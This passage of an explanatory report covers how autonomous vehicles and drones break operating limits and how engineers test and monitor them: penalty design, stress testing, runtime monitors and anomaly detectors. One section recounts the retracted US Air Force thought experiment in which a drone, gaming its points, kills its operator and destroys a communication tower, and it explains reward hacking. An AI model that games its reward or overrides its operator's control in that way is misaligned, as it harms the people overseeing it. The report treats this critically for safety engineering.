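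Even if Waymo's cars broke the rules less often than human drivers, the company would still have good reason to fix a known fault, because a software fault can affect thousands of cars in several cities at once, while one driver's bad habit affects the buses on that driver's route. A repair can also reach all of those cars within weeks. The school bus fix reached the last car 18 days after Waymo's decision, but the company's engineers had to identify the right cause first.

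Waymo runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States, so it has had more chances to encounter unusual roads and more failures to report. Its long list of recalls therefore doesn't show that its cars are worse than its competitors'. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but doesn't state what prompted it. To compare Waymo with Tesla, Amazon's Zoox or the Chinese company Baidu, regulators would need each company to report how many closed lanes, stopped school buses and police signals its cars encountered, and how many they handled wrongly.

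## Could a planner break a limit because its goal favours doing so?

One of Waymo's explanations for its cars entering closed freeway lanes was that they had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. If that is right, the cars' priorities led them to break the limit. The best-known story of this kind, about a military drone, describes an event that never happened.

### The drone that attacked its operator

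In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which a drone searched for surface-to-air missile sites to destroy. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*. He said his team then trained the drone to lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to contact it.

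The story spread online, and on 2 June the Air Force denied it. A spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military, according to a notice quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation*. The War Zone had pointed out that the headquarters press office might not know about every small test at Hamilton's base, but Hamilton's statement in his correction that "we've never run that experiment" removes most of that doubt.

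Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and the logic is sound given its assumptions. If points come only from destroyed missile sites, anything that prevents a refusal raises the score, and penalising one way of preventing it leaves the others available. Engineers call this reward hacking, which Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) describe in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* as a robot maximising its reward in a way its designer did not intend.

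But the story depends on an unstated rule that the drone may fire unless someone says no. Killing the operator helps the drone only under that rule. If the drone needs approval for every strike, it can't earn any more points once the operator is dead, and it would have needed approval to strike the operator too.

The story also gives no evidence that training would produce such an attack. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more points. To learn this attack, the drone would need a simulator that included an operator and a tower it could destroy, and that let it keep firing afterwards. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when a geofence or another block could prevent it.

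### When a short cut outweighs a penalty

In the invented medicine drone example, the planner took a shortcut past the helipad because the time saved was worth more points than the penalty. It would also cut through the outer ring, which closes when a helicopter runs its engines, if doing so saved a minute (60 points) and the penalty for entering was 50 points.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points fixes that case, but not the uncertain ones. If the camera software gives only a 4% chance that the ring is closed, the expected penalty is 0.04 × 1,000, or 40 points, which is still less than 60. The planner enters whenever:

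probability that the zone is closed × penalty < value of the short cut

With these numbers, the planner enters whenever it estimates the probability of a violation at below 6%. If its 4% estimates are accurate, one in 25 of the shortcuts it takes at that estimate will be a violation.

The designer would need a penalty above 60,000 points to keep the drone out when there is only a 0.1% chance that the helicopter's engines are running. The drone would then take the long way round almost every time, because camera software can rarely be 99.9% sure that the engines are off. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with safety constraints, notes that penalty methods often need large weights or weights tuned to the problem, which can make behaviour overly conservative.

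A designer can also make the penalty grow with how far the drone goes inside the limit. If each metre inside saves half a point, a penalty of 0.8 points a metre keeps the drone out. But if a crane blocks the usual route and the saving rises to one point a metre, the drone will cross the limit. *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) gives the general rule that a penalty of this kind works as well as a hard constraint only if its weight exceeds the most the planner could gain per unit by relaxing the limit. Designers are unlikely to know that value in advance.

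If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the drone always crosses slightly, whatever finite weight the penalty has. With a weight of *w*, the penalty at *d* metres inside is *wd*² and the net gain is 0.5*d* − *wd*², which is greatest at *d* = 0.25/*w*. A weight of 1 leads to a 25-centimetre violation and a weight of 100 to one of 2.5 millimetres.

Some published research on driving uses badly chosen penalties. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning. One of their checks finds the crash risk at which driving and not driving score equally. If a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 100 and staying parked earns nothing, driving scores better on average as long as the chance of a crash is below 10/110, or about 9%. Even under the most cautious scoring system they assessed, driving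 would score at least as well as not driving for a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits as well as results. One penalised changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that this would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. It could also discourage a car from leaving a lane that is about to close. These were research systems, so the findings don't show how robotaxi companies set their priorities.

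### What a hard constraint changes

A hard constraint rules out every path through the closed zone, which can leave the planner with no path at all. If a gust pushes the drone two metres into the zone, every path starts inside it, so the planner rejects them all, including the one that leads straight out.

*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this problem in controllers that repeatedly solve for the best next moves. When no solution satisfies the constraints, the controller can't produce a command, so an auxiliary controller has to take over. The paper turns the constraints back into penalties to avoid this. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the constraint hard while a permitted option exists and uses a penalty otherwise.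 If a gust pushed the drone into the ring, it would then fly back out, but it would never enter the ring to save time.

A hard constraint also does nothing about a zone the software has not recognised. The designer has to decide how likely a closure must be before the constraint applies. If the threshold is 50%, the drone flies through the ring when the chance of closure is 4%, just as it did with the 1,000-point penalty. If the threshold is 1%, it makes many needless detours.

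| Situation | 1,000-point penalty | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ring certainly closed, one-minute detour available | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| 4% chance that the ring is closed | Enters | Enters if the threshold is above 4% |
| Ring certainly closed, no other path | Enters if the delivery is worth more than 1,000 points | Has no path and needs a fallback |
| Ring closed, but the software is sure it is open | Enters | Enters |

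*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents a way to avoid running out of permitted commands. Before each command, the software calculates where a backup manoeuvre would take the vehicle. It allows only commands after which the backup manoeuvre could still reach a small region already proven safe, without breaking a limit on the way. If the learned controller outputs any other command, the software substitutes the nearest permitted one.

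In lane-keeping and quadrotor looping tasks, the method kept to its limits every time. The proof assumes that the vehicle moves exactly as its equations predict, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unexpected gust. The proof also assumes that the software has the right limits.

### Turning a limit into a score

Engineers don't have to wait for a planner to break a limit in service. They can search for violations in a simulator, starting by writing the limit as a number. For the helipad's inner ring, which is always closed, the number could be:

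score = shortest distance from the pad during the flight − 300 metres

A flight that stays at least 360 metres away scores 60, and one that comes within 280 metres scores −20. A negative score means a violation. Software can also calculate this score during a real flight.

Searching for conditions that make the score negative is called falsification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it as finding a starting condition and a series of inputs that lead the simulated system to break its specification. A score guides the search better than a pass-or-fail result. Flights at 360 and 301 metres both pass, but the score shows the second was much closer to a violation, so the search can next try conditions similar to that flight's.

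To check the drone's penalties, engineers could run a search that varies the length of the detour and the estimated chance that the outer ring is closed. The search would find that the drone enters the closed ring when the detour takes a minute and the estimate is below 6%, even if nobody had calculated that threshold. With more conditions to vary, the score can rise and fall in complicated ways and the search may miss a violation, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

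Falsification may also turn up failures so improbable that they hardly matter. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximise P(sequence of events), provided that the sequence ends in failure

Suppose a drone breaks its limit if six successive position errors add up to six standard deviations. The errors could be one of six standard deviations and five of zero, or six of one standard deviation each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a sequence is proportional to e^(−sum of squares/2). The six small errors are therefore e^15, or about three million, times as likely as the single large one. A search that rewards likely sequences would concentrate on small errors in the same direction, which are also harder for a position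 check to catch than one large error.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. The search needs no access to the system's internals. An extension looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would be useful for testing an update like the one that made Waymo's cars drive away from school buses too early. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures than the methods it was compared with, and failures that were more likely to occur.

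### TaxiNet

One of the most complete published examples concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A hand-coded controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

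In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they couldn't guess the gaps in the training data in advance. They varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and ran each test for 30 seconds.

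The aircraft could start up to eight metres from the centreline and point up to 30 degrees away from it, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres. After that, it had to stay there. An aircraft that settles one metre from the centreline in time scores 1.5 − 1, or 0.5. If it later drifts four metres away, its score falls to −2.5.

In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Failures were common enough that random sampling could find them.

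The researchers then compared the scores with the conditions. TaxiNet did badly in early morning light and where a crossing runway hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture soon after noon and moved across it. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

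They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and direction and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time without any change to the controller's priorities, so all the failures came from perception.

The researchers trained new versions of the network on the same number of pictures as the original:

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
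|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline there and did worse than the other new versions elsewhere. Adding pictures of known failures could even lower the success rate. When the researchers trained the 82% version further with extra pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. The same amount of further training with extra random pictures raised it to 85%.

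Fremont and colleagues state that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not intended for service. Both failure rates depend on the conditions they chose. An aircraft that normally starts near the centreline at midday would fail less often, so 44.8% does not estimate how often the original would have failed at an airport.

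### A lorry that passed 2,000 random tests

Random testing is much less useful when failures are rare. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving lorry system in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the lorry, and the researchers added errors to the position the lorry perceived for that vehicle. At 50 metres, the errors along the road had a standard deviation of two metres.

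The lorry never collided in 2,000 random runs, but the true collision rate under those conditions could be as high as one in 670, at 95% confidence. After training on 1,000 runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. That figure measures how well the search had learned to cause crashes, not the lorry's crash rate.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kind. Warner and colleagues therefore also tried a second method, which generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains on those and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the lorry could not physically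 have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers classed the other five as planner failures.

These were collisions rather than violations of an operating limit, but the same search could use the distance to a closed lane as its score. The result shows that 2,000 clean runs can miss failures that a directed search finds in a few hundred. But the planner was working from false positions, so the crashes aren't evidence that its goal favoured them. The researchers based the errors on an assumed upper limit instead of measuring a real sensor, and did not test whether the failures would occur on a road. Three of them work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company that supported the study.

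### Do simulated failures happen in the real world?

A simulator may render shadows badly or allow combinations of errors that no real sensor produces. Engineers could then spend months fixing failures that would never happen on the road, while missing others that the simulator can't reproduce.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this with a real car. They first simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitated while crossing, and about 2% were unsafe. They then repeated two unsafe and five safe versions on a test track, using a dummy pedestrian and a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

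Five of the eight runs of the unsafe versions were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the safe versions, 14 were safe. The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run, though eight runs are very few. If those eight were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of unsafe runs is about 24% to 91%.

The simulator was much worse at predicting distances. One version kept the car 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in the simulator but came within 1.94 metres on the track, measured from the centre of the car. When the researchers fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator, the simulated and real paths still differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds at worst. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

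The recordings suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In one, the software stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second, and in another it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between giving way and overtaking. These four runs are the closest example in these experiments of a planner's priorities leading it into danger, but the published analysis doesn't show how the planner scored the two options.

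A simulated failure is also useful if it suggests a cause that engineers can check separately. Boeing could test the shadow explanation by driving an aircraft along a real runway on clear and cloudy afternoons and comparing the network's estimates with the aircraft's measured position. Engineers would not need to reproduce a particular simulated run. If real shadows made no difference, they could discard that explanation and look for another.

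A more realistic simulator can filter out some false leads first, but it takes longer to run. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found failures in a crude simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start.

Engineers can also use the failures for training. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), learned planners failed more often in generated dangerous scenarios than in the original scenarios used to generate them. Further training on the dangerous scenarios reduced failures in critical scenarios more than further training on the originals did. TaxiNet's setback at the runway crossing is a reason to retest the whole system after such training, including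 in conditions it used to handle well.

None of these searches gives a failure rate for real roads or runways, because they focus on difficult conditions by design. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists several open questions, including when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk. In its models, neither testing by scenario nor testing by distance driven is always better. To turn simulated results into a rate, engineers would need to know how often each condition occurs in service and how often a failure in the simulator would also happen there.

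## How can a monitor warn that a limit is about to be crossed?

Simulator tests will miss some violations, so a vehicle also needs a runtime monitor that checks it against written rules while it operates. If the rule is just to stay inside a boundary, the monitor can raise an alarm only after the vehicle has crossed it. To warn in time, the monitor has to apply the rule to the vehicle's predicted positions as well as its current one.

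### Turning a sentence into a score

Take the rule "stay 30 metres inside the boundary for the next 10 seconds". Engineers have to write it in a form that software can calculate and that has only one meaning. Many use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what measured quantities must do over a period of time. The rule becomes:

always, from 0 to 10 seconds ahead: distance − 30 ≥ 0

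Suppose the software predicts the drone's distance inside the boundary at two-second intervals and gets 80, 62, 45, 33 and 28 metres. Subtracting 30 from each gives 50, 32, 15, 3 and −2. The rule has to hold at every moment, so its score is the lowest of these numbers, −2.

Engineers call this score the robustness. The same kind of score guides a search for violations in a simulator. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* that the size of a negative score also gives some idea of how serious the violation is.

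The monitor raises an alarm at −2. The drone is still inside the boundary, and in the last prediction it is still 28 metres inside after 10 seconds. If the predictions are right, the crew has more than 10 seconds before any crossing.

STL builds longer rules from short ones, and each way of joining them has its own way of calculating the score:

| Part of the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The distance is at least 30 metres | Distance − 30 |
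| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A during a period | The lowest score in the period |
| A at some point during a period | The highest score in the period |

STL also has an "until" operator, which can express the rule that a driverless car behind a school bus must stay stopped until the bus's signals end. *FixDrive* (2025) checks simulated drives against the traffic laws of China and Singapore, which an earlier project had translated into a language based on STL. Its simplest example requires the car's speed to stay below 60 km/h throughout the journey.

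Scores can mislead when a rule mixes different quantities. If a drone has 5 metres to spare on distance and 2 metres a second to spare on speed, the combined score is 2, the smaller number, even though the two margins have different units. Dividing each margin by its limit first makes the margins easier to compare.

### How far ahead to look

The predictive geofence described earlier extrapolates the drone's present course, so a drone flying parallel to the boundary triggers no warning until it has started to turn towards the boundary.

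A more cautious monitor calculates every position the vehicle could reach, known as the reachable set, and applies the rule to the worst one. For example, a fixed-wing drone flying at 15 metres a second can cover 150 metres in 10 seconds, so a monitor that ignores the time needed to turn will raise an alarm whenever the drone is within 180 metres of the boundary. In a square field 500 metres across, the drone could avoid setting off the alarm only by staying in the middle 8% of the area.

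A better model of the drone makes the set smaller. If the drone is flying parallel to the boundary and can bank at up to 30 degrees, it needs about four seconds to turn towards the boundary and gets only 40 metres closer while turning. The alarm distance falls from 180 metres to about 157. This removes needless alarms without losing any real warnings, as long as the model is right about the wind and the drone's performance, both of which were a problem at Poole.

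*EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) describes a geofence that projects a cone in the direction the drone is heading, a middle option between a single path and a full reachable set. If the cone touches an obstacle or a closed area, the operator sees a red "STOP" sign and the software prepares a stop command for the flight controller.

Yan and colleagues instead calculate how likely a drone is to reach each position. They use radar, cameras and radio sensors to track drones whose operators don't share flight data. Because the pilot's intentions are unknown, the software runs several models of the drone's motion, including straight flight, acceleration and turns, and combines them into a forecast. The monitor issues warnings as the predicted risk passes set thresholds. Yan and colleagues report that this method gave earlier warnings in experiments on a real-time monitoring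 platform.

The method also uses the rule's score to decide which motion models are most plausible as a drone approaches a no-fly zone. This may help the software respond to a sudden turn, but the monitor then checks the rule using a position estimate that depends partly on that rule.

Someone still has to choose the thresholds. Suppose the forecast puts a drone 45 metres inside the boundary in 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, the drone has about a 7% chance of being less than 30 metres inside. A monitor set to warn at 5% raises an alarm now, while one set to 10% waits. Waiting avoids a needless alarm if the drone turns away, but leaves less time to act if it doesn't.

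Requiring several failed checks in a row reduces false alarms but also delays the warning. If random errors make 1% of checks fail independently, the chance that three given checks in a row all fail is one in a million. With one check a second, however, waiting for the third failure delays the alarm by two seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 metres.

The warning also has to leave enough room to turn or stop. An example geofence rule in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) sets the minimum time to the fence at 5.0, presumably in seconds. A drone flying straight at the fence at 25 metres a second would be 125 metres away when the warning came. That is enough for a multi-rotor drone that needs 115 metres to brake, but not for the fixed-wing drone that needs 170 metres to turn in still air.

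A monitor can also give early warning of limits that don't involve position. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) tested a robot that had to keep patrolling ten parts of a maze so that its information about each part stayed fresh. The monitor used an invariant set, a set of conditions that the robot should never leave if the patrol is working properly. When the patrol failed and the robot loitered in a few areas, the monitor raised an alarm well before the information about the neglected areas became too uncertain. A check of the uncertainty limit alone raised an alarm only once the robot had reached the limit. The invariant-set monitor raised no false alarms, but three trials per configuration are too few to estimate its false alarm rate.

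### Monitors on German drones

Adolf and colleagues wrote their rules for the German research drones after interviewing the engineers responsible for each component. They used Lola, a language that treats the readings from each sensor as a stream and calculates new streams from them. One rule checks that a landing doesn't take longer than 20 seconds. Another compares the distance between successive GPS positions with the distance the drone should have flown at its measured speed, and flags a difference of more than a metre.

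The GPS rule can catch a sudden jump, but it would miss the slow drift described earlier. The monitor receives data 50 times a second, so a false signal that shifts the position by half a metre a second shifts it by only a centimetre between readings.

Adolf and colleagues ran the rules on flight logs and then on a real flight computer connected to a simulated world. The monitor hardly changed the timing of the flight software, although processing 100 readings at once disturbed it slightly. They tested the monitor only in the laboratory, not under real vibration, weather or radio interference.

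Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, put the monitor for one of these drones, the superARTIS helicopter, on a separate chip. They used RTLola, a related language that can combine data arriving at different rates. The chip shares no memory or processor time with the flight controls, so a rule that needs a lot of computation can't slow them down. The monitor checked all 12 sides of a geofence at once and used less than 2.1 watts at its peak.

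The drone's flight path crossed the geofence several times. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that a poor position estimate could be the reason. They also pushed an aircraft across an enclosed yard by hand and found that its GPS speed readings were wrong by up to 1.5 metres a second, mainly because of reflected signals. If a monitor used a speed that was wrong by 1.5 metres a second to predict a position 10 seconds ahead, it would be 15 metres out.

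The project then moved to Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric aircraft. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes rules for the company's VoloDrone, which can carry up to 200 kg of cargo. The geofence rule now calculates the distance to each side of the fence and estimates how soon the drone will cross it. Another rule gives the remote-control computer 200 milliseconds to switch to a backup after losing its main controller. A third compares the positions that other aircraft broadcast with readings from a second sensor, because someone could fake the broadcasts.

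The team tested the rules on flight logs, in software simulations, on the aircraft's hardware and in flight, though not every rule reached a flight test. They found that the rules could stay the same at each stage, but the software supplying the data had to change. They therefore kept the two separate, so engineers could connect the monitor to new equipment without rewriting tested rules.

In the test flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground control station. A monitor on the ground is easier to install than one on the aircraft, but it gets its data by radio. If the link were lost, it would have no new data to check, just when the crew most needed a warning. The flight showed that the monitor could work alongside a real aircraft, but it did not measure how many dangerous situations the monitor catches.

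### NASA's route from sentence to software

Writing formulas by hand takes skill, and mistakes are easy to make when translating a requirement into code. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA project to automate most of the translation. Engineers write a requirement in restricted English in a program called FRET, which turns it into a formula. Another program, Ogma, translates the formula into Copilot, a language for runtime monitors, and Copilot generates the monitor's code. The monitor runs in ICAROUS, NASA's software for keeping autonomous drones clear of obstacles, other aircraft and closed areas.

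Their example requires a drone in flight to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from another aircraft. FRET divides a requirement into six fields:

- scope: while in flight mode
- condition: none in this case
- component: the aircraft
- the word "shall"
- timing: always
- response: more than 250 feet apart horizontally or more than 50 feet vertically

Replacing "or" with "and" in this rule can change the result. If the other aircraft is 200 feet away horizontally and 80 feet higher, the scores are −50 and 30. The drone satisfies the rule with "or", because the higher score counts, but not with "and", because the lower score counts. Dutle and colleagues use "and" when they describe the same setting in ICAROUS elsewhere in the paper. A person can probably tell what they mean, but a monitor's rule has to specify one or the other.

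The project was still under way in 2020. The team planned for the monitor to alert the operator to a violation, and the operator would then return the aircraft to a safe state. Each new requirement still needed new monitoring code, which the team would have to install before the flight. Ready-made rules with adjustable numbers could avoid some of that work.

A rule about the current distance between aircraft gives little time to react. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a Copilot rule that looks ahead. It calculates when two aircraft will be closest horizontally if neither changes speed or direction:

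time to closest approach = −(s · v) / |v|²

Here s and v are one aircraft's position and velocity relative to the other, and the dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. Suppose one aircraft is 1,000 metres east and 100 metres north of the other, and is moving west relative to it at 40 metres a second. The formula gives 40,000 / 1,600, or 25 seconds. By then the eastward gap will have closed, and the aircraft will be 100 metres apart.

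If the engineers set the limits at 150 metres and 30 seconds, the horizontal part of the rule fails while the aircraft are still a kilometre apart. The rule also has a similar test for height, and the alarm goes off only if both parts fail, so an aircraft passing far overhead doesn't trigger it.

The monitor's own code may also be wrong. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, a program that proves that the generated code gives the same results as the Copilot rule. While developing it, they found several bugs in Copilot, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof can't show that the engineers chose the right rule.

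NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors verified in this way. The monitors warned of potentially dangerous flight mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Warning of a mode change is easier than predicting a boundary crossing, because the software can check the GPS signal before switching and doesn't have to forecast the drone's path.

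### Sixty rules on a two-hour drive

*SENTIL* (2026) reports a test on a real autonomous vehicle. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, during a two-hour drive. It checked 60 rules 85 times a second and finished every calculation on time.

This is good evidence that the monitor can run fast enough on modest hardware, but not that its alarms are right. It made about 37 million checks during the drive, so even a one-in-a-million rate of chance failures would have caused about 37 false alarms in two hours.

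In another example, a car at a busy junction stayed close enough to its intended path to pass an ordinary rule. But the pedestrians' movements were uncertain, and the software calculated a 6% chance of a collision in the next 10 seconds. The rule on predicted risk allowed only 1%, so the monitor triggered an intervention that slowed the car and gave the pedestrians more room. The predicted risk returned to the permitted level within 1.8 seconds. With this kind of rule, a monitor can act before anything has gone wrong, but the 6% estimate is only as reliable as the model of how pedestrians move.

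### What developers monitor in practice

Many developers seem to use simpler checks. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked how developers monitored autonomous software while it ran. The most common answer was monitoring the values and ranges of variables (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that commands had their intended effect (16%).

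Only 34 people answered the question, and they could choose more than one method. The percentages may be shares of all answers rather than of people. The listed answers to a similar question, about how developers handled violations, add up to 97% before "other", which would be unlikely if many people had chosen several. Notifying a human operator was the most common response to a violation, at 30%.

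The survey also drew far more of its respondents from the space industry (40%) than from the automotive industry (9%). The paper appeared in 2025, but the answers date from April to June 2019, and the researchers are now repeating the survey. The results are a rough guide to what developers did in 2019 and may not describe today's robotaxi companies.

A range check is easy to write and can catch a failing sensor or a low battery. But it warns in advance only if its limit includes a safety margin or it checks a predicted value. More detailed monitoring takes more preparation. In one case in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the developers had not written detailed formal requirements, so the researchers had to work them out from a model of the system. The monitors they then generated identified violations while the system was running.

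### What if the rule is missing or the data is wrong?

The main objection to these monitors is that they check only what someone has written down, and often use the same data as the vehicle. A wrong position estimate or a misplaced boundary, like the one in Orlando, can therefore make the monitor wrong too.

But a rule can catch failures that its author did not foresee. Suppose a monitor on the Fire Scout had required the aircraft to be getting closer to its airfield 30 seconds after losing its link. The flight towards Washington would have broken that rule whether the cause was a late command, a programming error or a broken part. The crew could not have received the alarm over the lost link, so another system on board would have had to respond to it.

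A monitor can also check the assumptions behind its own rules. In the superARTIS example, it warns if the GPS receiver provides fewer than 10 updates in three seconds, or if it repeatedly has fewer than nine satellites in range. The monitor also calculates the drone's position from accelerometer data and raises an alarm if the GPS position differs by more than half a metre. Any of these warnings is a reason to distrust the geofence check too.

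Their limits are hard to set. The accelerometer rule adds up every reading since the start, so even the tiny sensor error in the earlier example would cause a false alarm after about 10 seconds. Restarting the calculation every five seconds would prevent that, but then a GPS drift of less than 0.1 metres a second would never reach the half-metre limit. At just under that rate, the position could be almost 60 metres wrong after 10 minutes.

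Engineers can instead include the sensor's possible errors in the rule. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language called RLola, which separates constant errors, such as those from poor calibration, from random errors that change with each reading. A simplified version of the paper's warehouse robot example shows why the difference matters.

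Suppose the robot must stay between 1 and 5 metres along an aisle. Its position sensor can be wrong by up to a metre, made up of a constant error of up to 0.9 metres and a random error of up to 0.1 metres. The sensor reads 0.8 metres and later 5.2 metres. At the first reading, the true position could be from −0.2 to 1.8 metres, and 60% of that range is outside the limit. At the second, it could be from 4.2 to 6.2 metres, and 60% of that range is also outside. If the live monitor raises an alarm only when more than 65% of the range is outside, it won't raise one for either reading.

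Yet the robot must have broken its limit at least once, because the sensor's constant error can't explain both readings. The reading of 0.8 is harmless only if the error makes the sensor read too low, and the reading of 5.2 only if it makes the sensor read too high. RLola's live monitor can miss this because it uses a fixed amount of memory and doesn't recheck all its earlier readings. A slower version examines the whole record afterwards and finds the contradiction. That is too late to prevent the violation, but it can show that a journey with no alarms was less safe than it seemed.

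Someone still has to think of the assumptions and write rules for them. At Durham, a vibration limit could have given a warning, but whoever set it would have needed to know that a worn motor could make the software miscalculate the drone's height.

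## Can a learned detector recognise situations nobody specified?

An anomaly detector learns from examples of normal operation and flags anything that differs enough from them. Unlike a rule-based monitor, it doesn't require engineers to list faults in advance, so it might detect a worn motor like the one suspected at Durham.

A learned detector can flag things that aren't problems, though. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) distinguishes a fault (a defect in part of the system) from an anomaly (a departure from expected behaviour) and a failure (the loss of a function). A chipped propeller is a fault. If it makes the drone vibrate more than usual, the vibration is an anomaly, but the drone may still finish its route without breaking a limit.

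### Rebuilding the flight data

One common detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Engineers train it on normal flights. Because it has so few numbers to work from, it must rely on how the readings normally relate to each other, and it rebuilds them poorly when those relationships change. The difference between the original and rebuilt readings, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

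Suppose a plane's roll rate, in degrees per second, is normally twice the commanded angle of its ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make it roll. The autoencoder then has to store only the angle, which it can double to get the roll rate. Now suppose the ailerons jam, and the plane isn't rolling even though the command is for 5 degrees. The closest pair the autoencoder can produce is an angle of 1 and a roll rate of 2, so it is wrong by 4 and by 2. The average of the squared errors is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, compared with almost zero in a normal turn. A range check would have passed both values, because each is normal on its own.

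*ALFA* (2019) provides real data of this kind, from a fixed-wing drone whose control surfaces failed suddenly in flight. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe an early detector, tested on these flights, that learned during flight how the plane responded to its inputs and flagged any change in that response. *TGTV* (2026) used 47 of the flights: 36 with a fault, 10 without and one unlabelled. Its detector examines 31 kinds of reading in four-second stretches. If its score rises clearly only when the fault fills the whole stretch, the alarm comes four seconds after the fault begins, by which time a drone flying at 25 metres a second has travelled 100 metres.

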